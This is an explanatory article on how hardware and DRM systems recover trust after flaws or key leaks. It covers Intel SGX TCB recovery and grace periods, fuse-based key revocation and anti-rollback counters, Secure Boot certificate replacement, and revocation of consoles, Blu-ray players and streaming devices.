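Until April 2025, a verifier that relied only on Intel's signatures could not tell whether it had the newest list or an older valid one. Beekman points out that an operator could therefore put off updates for a year without its customers noticing. Intel now publishes a signed index of its recoveries, so a verifier can compare the number in its list with the latest. Scott_R_Intel explains in *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes* that a verifier can also request a recovery between the two defaults. In March 2026, that was the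 only way to get the lists for TCB-R 19 and 20.

### Four recoveries compared

| Case | What was exposed | Fix | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow, announced August 2018 | SGX memory, including attestation keys | Microcode earlier in 2018, other software from August | No date in Intel's current summary |
| SGAxe, announced June 2020 | Attestation keys from a machine that Intel's service trusted | Microcode in June 2020 | No date in Intel's current summary |
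| Downfall, announced 8 August 2023 | Other programs' data, including SGX sealing keys | Microcode in August 2023 | August 2023 with "early" data, later that year for Intel's own service |
| TCB-R 19, announced 13 May 2025 | Potentially data in memory, through a processor flaw called Indirect Target Selection | Microcode in May 2025 | May 2025 with "early" data (too strict until August), May 2026 with "standard" |

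Foreshadow showed that software alone could extract an attestation key from an SGX processor. Intel had microcode ready before the announcement, so owners could start patching at once.

Recovery went less smoothly after SGAxe, which relied on a leak called CacheOut. Researchers had announced CacheOut in January 2020, more than four months before Intel released the microcode to fix it. An "UpToDate" status can only mean that a machine has the fixes that exist, and during those months Intel had no safe version to move machines to, so recovery could not begin.

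Downfall affected many of the Xeon processors in cloud data centres, and Intel knew about it for nearly 12 months before the public did. This time Intel offered "early" data as soon as it disclosed the flaw, so cautious verifiers did not have to wait for general enforcement. But some may have received the old data instead. One user found that this happened when the processor model's code was written in capital letters rather than lower case. There was no independent archive to check the data against.

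A verifier using "early" data therefore trusted vulnerable machines for about a year, all of it before the announcement. If Intel handled a similar flaw under its current policy, a verifier using the default data would trust vulnerable machines for about two years.

In 2025 Intel made the opposite mistake. Scott_R_Intel announced in *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update* that the "early" data had been "over-enforcing" since mid-May. On some processors, loading the Indirect Target Selection fix from the operating system should have been enough, but Intel's list gave the best status only to machines with a new BIOS. Intel planned to correct the data for three groups of processors on 8 August, about 12 weeks after the error began, and for the rest later. Operators then had to download new certificates, and verifiers had to refresh their stored data. Verifiers using the default data were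 not affected.

### How quickly should verifiers enforce a fix?

Enforcing a fix before operators can install it shuts down services that were working. Suppose a cloud company can patch 5% of its servers a week without disrupting its customers. If verifiers enforce the fix on the first day, they reject all of them. After six weeks they still reject 70%, and after 20 weeks they reject none.

Fixes can also cause new problems. In 2022, Intel planned to start enforcing one set of updates on 19 July. According to Sahira_Intel, in *Change to Planned Attestation Service (EPID) Enforcement Date for recent microcode/software updates*, it postponed enforcement, aiming for no later than 18 April 2023, because of feedback from partners and functional problems on some products. The updates did fix the security flaws. If Intel had kept the July date, operators would have had to choose between failing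 attestation and risking the functional problems.

The argument for a short grace period is that confidential computing is supposed to protect customers from the operator, who decides when to patch. The grace period gives operators time to test the update, but a dishonest operator can use that time to run the published attack on its own machines while they are still rated "UpToDate" under the default data. Fortanix sells attestation services and so benefits from making customers worry about this, but Beekman's argument holds regardless.

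Twelve months is hard to justify as a default for servers. The company in the example would finish patching after 20 weeks, but verifiers would keep accepting unpatched machines for another 32. A longer period makes more sense for home computers, whose owners may never install a BIOS update. A verifier that releases valuable secrets to servers would do better to use the "early" data and set a grace period of a few weeks, which it can extend if an update turns out to be faulty. It could also keep ordinary services running on out-of-date machines and withhold only the most sensitive keys.

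Intel eventually stops issuing fixes for old processors. After general updates end, it may offer further updates for a fee. Later, it stops assessing the processor for flaws, and from the next recovery onward it no longer gives the processor a positive status, however well the owner has maintained it.

### Marking a version or revoking a machine

A recovery deals with a flaw that many machines share. Revocation deals with a key that somebody has copied from one machine.

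| | TCB recovery | Certificate revocation |
|---|---|---|
| What Intel marks as bad | A version, on every processor of a model | One machine's certificate |
| What Intel has to know | That the version has a flaw | Which key leaked |
| Where the verifier looks | TCB Info | The certificate revocation list |
| What an honest owner can do | Install the fix | Get new keys, if that is possible |

(The status "Revoked" in TCB Info belongs in the first column, despite its name. It condemns a version, not an individual machine.)

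After a software flaw like Foreshadow, recovery is much more useful than revocation. Intel cannot know which machines' keys an attacker has stolen, but it doesn't need to, because every machine that installs the fix gets a new key and the stolen keys all belong to the old version. Revocation is better when Intel knows which key to revoke and the version is sound. When Intel revoked the TEE.fail bot's key, owners of other processors did not have to do anything.

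### When there is nothing to patch

TEE.fail, the physical attack that Chuang and colleagues reported to Intel, works on fully updated machines, and no fix is coming. Intel could raise the version number, and every processor would compute a new PCK. But anyone with a processor and the equipment could copy its new key the same way as the old one.

Raising the number would help against a thief who has copied a key but no longer has the processor, for example after selling it. A thief who copied only the PCK, and not the keys from which the processor computes it, could not compute the next version's PCK. Ordinary recoveries can therefore limit how long stolen keys are useful, even when Intel carries them out for unrelated reasons.

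Not all TCB recoveries change the PCK. On the fourth-generation Xeon processors that TEE.fail affects, TCB-R 20 required new microcode in the BIOS, which changes the PCK, but TCB-R 21 required only a new TDX module. The verifier reads the module's version from the attestation report, not from the PCK certificate, so a thief with the PCK can forge a report that lists the required version. A PCK copied from one of these processors in October 2025 would have remained useful after TCB-R 21 unless Intel revoked its certificate.

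An owner can also give a single server new keys with the BIOS option "SGX Factory Reset", which makes the processors agree on new random platform keys. The owner then registers the machine again and gets certificates for a PCK unrelated to the old one. The machine can no longer read data encrypted with the old keys, so the owner has to move anything important before the reset.

After the reset, a thief can still use the old PCK until verifiers reject its version or Intel revokes its certificate. Intel also refuses to register processors that it has revoked, so a reset may not help the owner of one. If the thief copied the secrets that a processor uses to prove to Intel that it is genuine, new platform keys might not be enough.

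Elod, the forum user worried about second-hand processors, asked Intel which re-provisioning methods it officially supports after a PCK leaks, how long they take, and whether an owner could restore trust by combining them with an inspection and a locked enclosure. Nobody from Intel had replied by late November 2025. If only the PCK has leaked, a reset should work as long as the owner then guards the machine carefully, since the thief would need access to it again to copy the new key.

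## How are root keys replaced, and how do fuses stop a return to old firmware?

An attestation chip holds its own private keys and its manufacturer's public keys. Before running any firmware, the chip uses one of these public keys to check the manufacturer's signature on it, a process called secure boot. OpenTitan's *Mask ROM Signature Verification Module*, part of the design for an open-source security chip, notes that a firmware file also contains a public key, but that anyone can sign a file with their own key. The chip therefore accepts only keys that match those in its permanent memory.

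The matching private key stays with the manufacturer. If it leaks, anyone who has it can sign firmware that every device of that model will run. This is a class break, and giving each device its own attestation key does not prevent it.

On chips that derive their attestation keys from version numbers, as AMD's do, the thief's firmware could also obtain a genuine attestation key.

### Four keys and four fuses

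A manufacturer can prepare for a leak by giving each chip several root keys and a way to cancel them one at a time. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specifies this approach in an open design for a small security processor that companies build into data-centre chips. The manufacturer creates four elliptic-curve signing keys, plus either 32 post-quantum keys of one type or four of another.

The firmware file contains the list of all these keys' fingerprints, and the chip's fuses contain only a hash of the list. The hash takes 384 fuses, whereas storing all 36 fingerprints of 384 bits each would take 13,824. Each key also has one revocation fuse.

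When the chip starts, its permanent code checks the firmware as follows.

1. It hashes the list of fingerprints and compares the result with the fuses.
2. It checks that the key used to sign the firmware is on the list.
3. It checks that nobody has blown that key's revocation fuse.
4. It checks the signature.
5. It compares the firmware's security version number with a counter in the fuses.

The chip rejects the firmware if any check fails. A new key would change the hash, so the manufacturer has to create every key the chip will ever accept before the factory burns the fuses.

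Suppose a chip has four keys, numbered 0 to 3, and they leak one after another. The fuses below run from key 3 on the left to key 0 on the right.

| Event | Revocation fuses | Keys the chip accepts |
|---|---|---|
| The chip leaves the factory | 0000 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| Key 0 leaks, and the owner updates the chip | 0001 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Key 1 leaks, and the owner updates again | 0011 | 2, 3 |
| Key 2 leaks, and the owner updates again | 0111 | 3 |
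| Key 3 leaks | 0111 or 1111 | 3, or none |

The last row depends on the chip. *Revoke Secure Boot Keys on i.MX*, a guide to processors made by the Dutch company NXP, explains that one version of NXP's secure boot can revoke only the first three keys, while another can revoke all four. If the fourth key can't be revoked, whoever steals it can sign firmware for these chips for as long as they last. If it can be revoked, doing so stops the thief, but the chip then accepts no firmware and can't start. In both cases, the only complete fix is to replace the chip.

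The owner has to install firmware signed with key 1 before blowing the fuse for key 0. Otherwise, the chip will find only firmware signed with the revoked key the next time it starts.

A chip also has to restrict who can blow the fuses, or malicious software could destroy it by revoking every key. NXP's chips can lock these fuses during startup. In *i.MX8MP*, a question on NXP's forum, Bayou concluded that revoking a key seemed to take two boot loader updates, one to permit the change and another to lock the fuses again. A thief with key 0 is harder to stop because they can give their own firmware a valid signature. Unless the chip prevents it, that firmware could revoke the other keys and leave the device accepting only the stolen one.

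Mistakes in blowing fuses are permanent. In *SRK revocation on IMX RT1176 HABv4*, yosri_c reported that firmware signed with "SRK1" still started after the fuse for key 1 was blown. A reply pointed out that the signing file had selected the key with index 0. Some of NXP's labels are numbered from 0 and others from 1, so yosri_c had probably revoked the wrong key.

### Why each increment uses up a fuse

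An attacker can reinstall old firmware that the manufacturer signed and later found to be flawed, then exploit the flaw, as researchers did with AMD's EPYC Milan. Revoking a stolen key does not prevent this, because the old firmware's signature is still valid. The manufacturer could revoke the signing key after every flaw, but it would soon run out of keys.

Anti-rollback counters prevent a return to old firmware. The signed part of each firmware file includes a security version number, and the chip rejects any file whose number is lower than the count in its fuses.

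An ordinary binary counter would not work, because going from 3 (011) to 4 (100) means clearing two bits, and nobody can restore a blown fuse. The chip therefore counts how many fuses are blown:

| Count | Fuses |
|---|---|
| 0 | 00000000 |
| 1 | 00000001 |
| 2 | 00000011 |
| 3 | 00000111 |

However the count is encoded, n fuses can record at most n increments, because the only way to change the count is to blow at least one more fuse. Eight fuses can therefore count only to eight, whereas eight ordinary bits can count to 255. Some chips also use several fuses for each bit in case one fails, which lowers the maximum count further.

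Caliptra requires a counter that can reach at least 64. How long that lasts depends on how often the manufacturer raises it:

| Increments a year | 32 increments last | 64 increments last |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 years | 32 years |
| 4 | 8 years | 16 years |
| 12 | 2 years 8 months | 5 years 4 months |

Two a year is about how often Intel carries out TCB recoveries, so 64 is plenty at that rate. It would not be enough for a manufacturer that raised the number with every monthly release. Once the counter is full, the chip can still install new firmware, but it cannot block any version that already has the highest number. (AMD's hash-chained keys avoid using up fuses, because an AMD chip running old firmware gets an old key instead of refusing to start.)

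CHIPS Alliance expects manufacturers to use the counter "sparingly". Doing so saves fuses and lets owners return to an earlier version if an update is faulty, which CHIPS Alliance calls critical for the largest cloud companies. An owner could run firmware with version number 8 for a month while the fuses still read 7, and blow the next fuse only when satisfied with the update. An attacker could also reinstall version 7 during that month. Caliptra's attestation certificates list both the firmware's version number and the fuse value, so a verifier can tell whether a chip is running the fix and whether it can still return to the earlier version.

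If a thief has the signing key, only revoking the key helps, because the thief can give malicious firmware any version number and so get past the counter.

### The Nintendo Switch

Nintendo's Switch console uses fuses in this way. Each version of its system software has an expected number of blown fuses, though not every update raises that number. When the console starts, the boot loader compares the expected number with the actual count. It blows the missing fuses if too few are blown, and stops the console from starting if too many are. Hobbyists who documented the system found that the expected number is five for version 4.0 and six for version 5.0, so a console that has started normally with 5.0 cannot go back to 4.0.

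This protection depends on the code that reads the fuses. In 2018 researchers published a flaw in the permanent startup code of the first Switch consoles. The flaw let owners run their own software before Nintendo's boot loader and so skip the fuse check. They could also install newer system software without blowing more fuses. Nintendo could fix the flaw only in consoles it had not yet made.

### When signing keys leak

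In 2023 criminals broke into the Taiwanese computer maker MSI and published stolen files. The security company Binarly found that the files included private keys that signed the firmware of 57 MSI products, and others used for Intel Boot Guard on 116 products. A PC maker burns a fingerprint of its key into fuses at the factory, and Boot Guard checks the first part of the PC's firmware against that fingerprint. MSI could change how it signed future products but had no practical way to replace the fingerprint in computers it had already sold.

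Other parts of a PC's secure boot use keys in rewritable firmware memory. Microsoft (2025) describes the system, called UEFI Secure Boot, as a hierarchy:

- The Platform Key, which usually belongs to the PC maker, authorises changes to the Key Exchange Keys.
- A Key Exchange Key, which may belong to Microsoft or the PC maker, authorises changes to two lists.
- The allowed list (DB) contains certificates for software that may run before Windows starts.
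- The forbidden list (DBX) contains software and certificates that the PC must reject.

In 2024 Binarly reported that hundreds of PC models had a Platform Key meant only for testing, a flaw it named PKfail. The firmware supplier AMI had given its customers sample keys with the words "DO NOT TRUST" in the certificate, and several manufacturers sold computers without replacing them. Somebody had also published one of the private keys online. Anyone with that key and sufficient access to an affected PC could change its lists and run malicious software before Windows.

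Like the MSI leak, PKfail was a class break, and it affected competing manufacturers because they had used the same key. But it was easier to repair, because a manufacturer could replace the Platform Key with a firmware update.

### Three years of blocking old Windows boot managers

Revocation can still be slow when it relies on rewritable memory. In 2023, malware called BlackLotus got around Secure Boot with old versions of the Windows boot manager, the program that starts Windows. PCs still accepted these versions, despite their known flaws, because Microsoft had signed them.

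Microsoft's *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* (2023) tracks the response. Microsoft began by blocking vulnerable boot managers individually. In April 2024 it changed its approach and offered to block the 2011 certificate behind all of them. This now takes four steps:

1. Windows adds a new 2023 certificate to the PC's allowed list.
2. It installs a boot manager signed under that certificate.
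3. It puts the 2011 certificate on the forbidden list.
4. It stores a minimum version number in the firmware. Newer boot managers compare their own number with it and refuse to run if theirs is lower.

The old boot managers don't contain this version check, so the fourth step cannot replace the third.

Microsoft published its first fixes in May 2023. In the summer of 2026, the block on the 2011 certificate was still optional, and Microsoft had set no date for making it compulsory, though it has promised at least six months' warning. Until an owner opts in, an attacker with administrator rights can still make a PC with all its ordinary updates run a vulnerable boot manager.

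Microsoft has good reasons for caution. After the block, old recovery drives and installation disks no longer start the PC, and some virtual machines fail to start. Some HP and Qualcomm-based computers need new firmware before the block can be applied. Making the block compulsory too early could lock millions of people out of working computers to protect them from malware that most will never encounter.

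Unlike a blown fuse, the block is also reversible. Microsoft's recovery instructions include resetting the Secure Boot keys to factory settings, which removes the block. This helps someone whose PC won't start, but it lets an owner run an old boot manager.

### Replacing the 2011 certificates

The 2011 certificates were also about to expire. Microsoft had to install replacements on PCs from many manufacturers, an unusually large test of changing root keys in devices people already own.

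| 2011 certificate | Expired in 2026 | What it signs |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Corporation KEK CA | 24 June | Changes to the allowed and forbidden lists |
| Microsoft UEFI CA | 27 June | Other companies' boot software, and firmware on add-in cards |
| Microsoft Windows Production PCA | 19 October | The Windows boot manager |

After these certificates expire, a PC without the replacements still starts and receives ordinary Windows updates, according to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026). Such a PC no longer receives new boot managers or additions to the forbidden list, so it cannot block boot software later found to be dangerous. The owner can still install the replacements after expiry. Arden White of Microsoft (2026) called the dates "hard deadlines" but said that the procedure for installing the new certificates would not change.

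Microsoft started cautiously, with the first monthly update to include a group of "High Confidence" devices released in January 2026 (Microsoft, *Updates and announcements*, 2026). By June, that group included the vast majority of supported consumer PCs for which Microsoft had diagnostic data (Windows Latest, *Windows 11 is now automatically rolling out the Secure Boot 2023 certificate*, 2026). Their owners did not have to do anything.

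Other PCs had more trouble, mostly because of their firmware. Windows Latest's *Microsoft and OEMs couldn't fix all Secure Boot errors* (2026) collected complaints from an online session that Microsoft and the PC makers held in July:

- An administrator of more than 7,000 HP laptops found in testing that installing the certificates made the computers ask for their disk-encryption recovery keys. On one model, this happened every time.
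- Another had about 700 HP laptops that accepted the new allowed-list certificates but not the new Key Exchange Key.
- HP removed some older models from its list of supported devices because their firmware memory was too small for the new certificates.

Earlier in the year, a Windows Latest writer had replaced a desktop's motherboard after failing to fix its firmware. These cases do not show how common the problems were, because people with working computers had little reason to attend.

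Microsoft could not update every PC alone, because changing the Key Exchange Keys requires the Platform Key. Microsoft (2026) therefore tells owners of blocked PCs to contact the manufacturer, which may no longer support the model. Windows Central adds that PCs Microsoft does not support, including those running Windows 10 without extended updates, will not get the new certificates. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about the Secure Boot update process* describes the customer as "ultimately responsible" for the update.

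All the 2011 certificates had expired by 24 October, and Maldonado (2026) reported in *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente* that PCs without the replacements were still starting. There was no mass failure, largely because expiry did not disable anything. PCs without the new certificates will be at greater risk when Microsoft next has to block a dangerous boot manager.

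The change also leaves the BlackLotus problem unsolved on many PCs. Adding the 2023 certificates does not remove the 2011 ones, and a PC's firmware does not reject an old boot manager just because its certificate has expired. The owner or Microsoft still has to add the old certificate to the forbidden list.

*Windows PCs missing key updates could lose security fixes in 2027* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Microsoft will also replace the certificates for Windows Update. *Microsoft documents Windows 11 27H2 with PQC UEFI Secure Boot* (Linington) reports that Microsoft plans post-quantum signatures for Secure Boot, optional in Windows 27H2 and on by default in 2028. Microsoft's documentation for these signatures covers 256 KB of firmware memory, so PCs with little room may have trouble again.

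### Guarding the signing key

A root key is so hard to replace that manufacturers have good reason to spend heavily on protecting it. They usually keep the private key in a hardware security module with no network connection. Staff carry each new firmware file to the module and carry the signature back. This is slow, but a chip maker may sign only a few releases a year. Attackers who break into the company's network cannot copy the key, though they might still insert malicious code into a file before staff sign it.

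A manufacturer can also require several people to approve each signature. Suppose any three of five keyholders must agree, and each has a 5% chance of being bribed or hacked. If those chances are independent, the probability that an attacker gets three or more is about 0.12%, compared with 5% for a single keyholder. The manufacturer can still sign updates after losing two keyholders. In practice, the chances are not independent, because colleagues tend to use the same software and work for the same boss.

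Caliptra can enforce a similar rule inside the chip. If a chip's fuses contain a hash of the owner's keys, the firmware needs the owner's signature as well as the manufacturer's. A thief who steals only the manufacturer's signing keys then cannot run malicious firmware on that chip. Caliptra can also require a post-quantum signature as well as the elliptic-curve one, so the thief would need two private keys from the manufacturer.

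The spare keys need protection too, possibly for decades, because the manufacturer has to create them before it makes the chip. If it keeps all four in the same module, one theft may expose them all and make the revocation fuses useless.

CHIPS Alliance recommends creating LMS keys, a type of post-quantum key, in several modules in different parts of the world. With Caliptra's settings, each LMS key can make 2<sup>15</sup>, or 32,768, signatures. The module must never use the same part of a key twice, because an attacker could use the two signatures to forge a third. Ordinary backups are dangerous because a restored copy might reuse parts that the original had already used. With 32 separate keys, the manufacturer can give each module its own and still sign updates if a fire destroys one site.

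### Owners who install nothing

None of these precautions changes a chip that its owner never updates. If key 0 leaks, the manufacturer can switch to key 1 the same day, but each chip's fuse for key 0 stays intact until the chip runs newly signed firmware, or receives a signed command, that blows it. Advancing the anti-rollback counter also requires newly signed firmware or a signed command on each chip.

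Most owners want the update because it protects them. But an owner who wants to keep using an old flaw, or to run firmware signed with the stolen key, can avoid it by leaving the chip disconnected. A verifier can reject the chip's attestation if it shows an old fuse count. But if the owner doesn't need to attest, a disconnected chip that left the factory with its revocation fuses at 0000 will keep accepting firmware signed with key 0 for as long as the chip works.

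## What happened when console makers and film studios revoked devices whose owners went offline?

Manufacturers of games consoles and film players have about twenty years' experience of revoking devices against their owners' wishes. The owner has the device at home, may want to use it in ways the manufacturer forbids, and can disconnect it from the internet. Manufacturers usually could not switch the device off, but they could withhold what the owner did not already have, such as online matches or new films.

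### Banning an Xbox

A modern console leaves the factory with its own private key and certificate, which it uses to prove its identity to the manufacturer's servers when it goes online. The manufacturer bans a console by adding its certificate to a list on those servers, which then refuse the connection. The owner can't change that list by modifying the console's software.

In November 2009, Microsoft banned many Xbox 360 consoles from its online service, Xbox Live, because their owners had modified them to play copied games. The Register's *Microsoft boots modders off Xbox Live* (2009) reports that the company had warned owners a year earlier. Microsoft said only that it had banned "a small percentage" of more than 20 million members. The trade magazine MCV reported that press estimates ranged from 600,000 to one million, or 3% to 5% of members. According to EFF, a US digital rights group,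 Microsoft rejected the higher figure but did not give its own. EFF still thought the number was large because so many banned consoles had appeared for sale on eBay and craigslist.

The banned consoles still worked offline. Advanced Television's *Xbox pirates 'must buy new box'* (2009) explains that owners had to buy another console to play online again. Shops typically charged about $100 for the modification, according to Digital Trends, so someone who only played alone could keep playing free games for that price and lost very little. The ban mattered more to someone who wanted to play *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* against friends, because it coincided with the game's release. MTLR's *Microsoft Bans ‘Modded’ XBoxes from XBox Live* (2009) describes a law firm's complaint that Microsoft had chosen the date to collect more subscription fees before banning players.

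Some owners unplugged the network cable while they played copied games. TechRadar's *Microsoft bans modified Xbox users from playing*, which covered an earlier round of bans, cited reports that Microsoft blocked their consoles anyway. The consoles may have kept a record and sent it when they next connected. The safe choice was to keep a modified console offline permanently and buy a second one for online play.

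Other owners with full control of a banned Xbox 360 gave it a new identity by replacing its keys and certificate with a set copied from a console that Microsoft had not banned. This worked until Microsoft banned the copied identity as well. Unlike anyone with HDCP's master key, these owners could not create new identities, so each replacement had to come from another real console.

### Nintendo's bans

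Nintendo could not repair the startup flaw in the first Switch consoles, so owners could keep modifying them. TorrentFreak's *Nintendo Switch Piracy is “Unstoppable”* quotes the makers of one modification, who promised it would be "completely future proof". But in 2018 a hacker called SciresM studied what happens when a Switch goes online, and advised owners not to pirate games because Nintendo would catch them.

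GamesIndustry.biz's *New security measure from Nintendo 'perfectly prevents' digital piracy on the Switch* reports SciresM's finding that Nintendo can check whether a player has data from a genuine cartridge for the right game. According to Game Developer, a downloaded game comes with an encrypted ticket that identifies the game, the console and the buyer's account. If somebody copies the download to another console, the ticket does not match, and Nintendo can ban that console immediately.

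Nintendo can also ban a cartridge. If an owner copies a cartridge and somebody plays the copy online, Nintendo may block the certificate that the copy and the original share. According to Nintendo Insider, SciresM later found confirmation that Nintendo was doing this. This worried people who buy used games, because a banned cartridge looks like any other.

In May 2025, shortly before launching the Switch 2, Nintendo introduced a user agreement that allowed it to make a console unusable remotely if it found pirated games or modifications (Fortune, 2025). The bans that owners reported in June were milder. These owners had used a MIG cartridge, which plays games from a memory card, and their consoles could no longer connect to Nintendo's online services. BGR's *Nintendo Just Banned A Ton Of Switch 2 Consoles* says that a banned console still played games offline, so the many headlines that called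 these consoles "bricked" overstated the ban. It adds that a factory reset did not lift the ban. According to BGR's *Nintendo Switch 2 Bans*, the owner of a banned console also lost downloads from Nintendo's shop and online backups of saved games.

Some of the people affected had not pirated anything. Android Authority reports bans on owners who said they had used the MIG cartridge only for copies of games they had bought. A ban on a device can also punish its next owner. *The secondhand Switch 2 market is already a minefield of bricked consoles* (Android Authority, 2025) describes a buyer who got a used Switch 2 for $50 less than a new one and discovered the ban while setting it up at home. Walmart refunded the buyer, but TechRadar warned that someone who bought from a stranger on eBay might not get a refund. Several outlets reported this same purchase, so the coverage does not show how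 common the problem was.

Nintendo's *Error Codes* describes these bans as permanent, but Nintendo can reverse them. In a later wave of Switch 2 bans, owners in Asia, Europe and the United States said they had used only genuine games. Notebookcheck reports that some consoles were working again within two days, and that customer support blamed a server error. A list on a server is easy to correct, but if Nintendo had disabled the consoles themselves, it might not have been able to reach them to undo the mistake.

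### New discs that old keys cannot open

Film studios could not rely on a server, because many disc players never go online. The Advanced Access Content System (AACS), which encrypts films on Blu-ray and its former rival HD DVD, puts the revocation on the disc. AACS LA (2019), the body that licenses the system, describes how it works:

1. Each player receives a set of secret device keys in the factory.
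2. Each disc has a media key, which unlocks the keys to the film.
3. The disc also has a media key block, which contains the media key encrypted in several different ways.
4. A player in good standing can decrypt one of these copies. A revoked player cannot decrypt any of them.

If somebody extracts a player's keys, AACS LA issues a new block for future discs. Schneier on Security's *AACS Cracked?* points out that keeping the player offline does not help its owner, because the revocation comes with the next film. Changing the player's software does not help either, because the player lacks a key for the new discs.

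The simplest block would contain one encrypted copy of the media key for every player that has not been revoked. AACS numbers its players with 31 bits, which allows for about 2.1 billion. At 16 bytes a copy, the block could take up 34 GB, more than a single-layer Blu-ray disc can hold.

### The subset-difference method

AACS uses a much shorter block, based on a method by Naor, Naor and Lotspiech (2002), in *Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers*. It arranges the players at the bottom of a tree. Here is a tree with eight:

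```
              root
           /        \
         A            B
       /   \        /   \
      C     D      E     F
     / \   / \    / \   / \
    1   2 3   4  5   6 7   8
```

The authority divides the players that are still allowed to play films into groups. Each group contains every player below one point in the tree except those below some lower point. Each group has its own key, and the disc must carry a copy of the media key encrypted under each group's key.

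Suppose the authority revokes players 3 and 6. It follows the paths up from both until they meet at the root. The path from 3 goes through A and the path from 6 goes through B, so one group is every player below A except 3, and the other is every player below B except 6. The disc needs two entries, one for each group.

If it revokes players 1 and 3 instead, their paths meet at A. The remaining players below A form two groups, one with everybody below C except 1 and the other with everybody below D except 3. Everybody below the root except those below A forms a third group.

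| Revoked players | Groups on the disc | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 6 | {1, 2, 4} and {5, 7, 8} | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | {2}, {4} and {5, 6, 7, 8} | 3 |

With r revoked players, the authority joins paths r − 1 times. Each join creates at most two groups, and there may be one more at the top, so the disc never needs more than

2(r − 1) + 1 = 2r − 1

entries. Naor and colleagues found in simulations that the average was about 1.25r, and AACS LA gives 1.28r. Revoking 10,000 players therefore takes about 12,800 entries, or 205 kB of encrypted keys.

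Player 1, but not player 3, must be able to compute the key for "everybody below A except 3". The authority picks a random secret for A and uses a one-way function to derive secrets for C and D, and from those, secrets for players 1 to 4. The group's key is derived from the secret at position 3. Each player below A receives only the secrets that branch off its own path. Player 1 gets the secrets at 2 and D, and can compute the one at 3 from the one at D. Player 3 gets the secrets at 4 and C, and cannot compute the one at 3 from either. Player 6 gets none of A's secrets, so players 3 and 6 cannot compute the key by pooling their secrets.

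The authority picks a separate random secret for every branch point, so each player must store several sets of keys. In the small tree a player stores seven keys, and in a tree for two billion players it stores about 500. But it only has to decrypt one entry, however many players the authority has revoked, whereas each revocation in EPID's signature lists made more work for every honest device.

### The race in 2007

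AACS, the copy protection system for HD DVD and Blu-ray discs, can give each player its own keys or let several players share a set. In early 2007, attackers extracted keys from PC programs that played the discs, including WinDVD. The EFF pointed out that revoking those keys would affect everyone who used the programs, whether or not they had copied a film.

AACS LA therefore had the software makers offer free online updates with new keys before discs carrying the revocation went on sale. Princeton CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007) explains why this took months. Issuing new keys is quick, but the makers also had to reorganise their programs, or attackers could have extracted the new keys the same way. Studios reportedly postponed some films to wait for the updates.

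| 2007 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late February | The first extracted player key appears online |
| 6 April | AACS LA announces the software updates |
| 17 May | The company SlySoft updates its copying program to open the new discs |
| 22 May | The first discs that revoke the leaked keys go on sale |

SlySoft broke the protection on the new discs five days before their release. Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007) reports that SlySoft had apparently extracted a key from another player and kept it secret until AACS LA had revoked all the known ones. AACS LA could revoke that key too, but its licence gave manufacturers 90 days' notice. In *AACS LA talks about cracked keys*, AACS LA representative Doherty said it could technically revoke a key overnight, but manufacturers needed the time to repair their products and get the updates to customers. An attacker with three spare keys could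 therefore keep opening new discs for most of a year. SlySoft later defeated the fourth version of the block, according to CDRinfo's *AnyDVD Bypasses Latest AACS Protection*.

A delay of a few months matters because films earn much of their money early. In Princeton CITP's *AACS* (2007), part of a series of posts on the system, the benefit of protecting a film is highest on its release date and then declines exponentially. In that model, a disc that stays secure for t days gives the studio a share of the possible benefit equal to

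1 − e<sup>−t/L</sup>

where L measures how slowly the benefit declines. If L is 30 days, a disc that attackers open after three weeks still brings half the benefit, and one that lasts 90 days brings 95%. A disc that they can open before its release brings none.

### When the authority might prefer not to revoke

To revoke a key, AACS LA first has to find out which one leaked. That is hard if an attacker keeps the player's keys secret and runs a website that unlocks films on request. Princeton CITP describes a countermeasure in which AACS LA sends the site a false disc header that only half of all players can open. The site's answer shows which half its keys come from, and AACS LA repeats the test with half of the remaining players. If the site uses one stolen set of keys and answers honestly, 31 tests are enough to identify one player among two billion. An attacker can make this much harder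 by accepting requests only from friends.

Even if AACS LA identifies the key, revoking it may do more harm than good. Suppose 500 films are on disc, and an attacker has used a secret player key to unlock 100 of them. Once the key is revoked, the attacker has no reason to keep it secret, and publishing it would let anybody unlock the other 400. If AACS LA does nothing, those 400 stay protected for now, but the attacker will keep unlocking a few more each week. Princeton CITP expected attackers to unlock films just slowly enough to make revocation not worth it.

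This dilemma exists because nobody can change a disc after it is pressed. The block on a disc from January 2007 includes an entry for every player that had not been revoked by then. Anyone with keys extracted from one of those players can open that disc for as long as it is readable, whatever AACS LA puts on later discs.

Honest customers could be worse off after a revocation. Digital Trends reports that WinDVD users needed Corel's update for discs they already owned as well as new ones. AACS can cause this because each new disc contains a list of revoked player programs, and a PC's disc drive keeps the newest list it has read. After a customer inserts one new disc, the drive can reject the old program even for an old film. This only happens if the drive enforces the list, and readers of Princeton CITP's posts described altered firmware for the Xbox 360's HD DVD drive that skipped the check.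 That firmware did not replace a missing device key, so it could not open new discs by itself.

### Streaming

A streaming service can revoke a device's access to old films as well as new ones, without pressing new discs. Many services use Google's Widevine system, in which a device requests a licence containing the film's keys when its owner wants to watch. If the device's Widevine key has leaked, the service can refuse the licence. Security researchers who extracted Widevine keys have handed them over so that Google and the services could revoke them.

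The service can also lower the picture quality. Widevine has three security levels. At the highest, L1, protected hardware decrypts the film, and at the lowest, L3, ordinary software does. Android Police notes that services such as Netflix and Disney+ rely on L1, and that a device without it may not get high-definition video. A fault dropped some Google Pixel phones to L3, and XDA Developers' *Some Google Pixel users face issues with HD Netflix playback* reports that Netflix then limited them to 540p, about a quarter of the pixels in full high definition. Google later fixed the fault. No key had leaked, but a service could downgrade a revoked phone in the same way.

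Lower quality also limits what a thief gains. In 2020, while Google was repairing a weakness in L3 for the second time in two years, it said that only low-quality streams were at risk (KrebsOnSecurity, 2020). Services can keep supporting cheap or old devices at L3 because a leak there does not expose their highest-quality copies. However, they cannot recall a film someone has already decrypted and saved.

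### Owners who need nothing more

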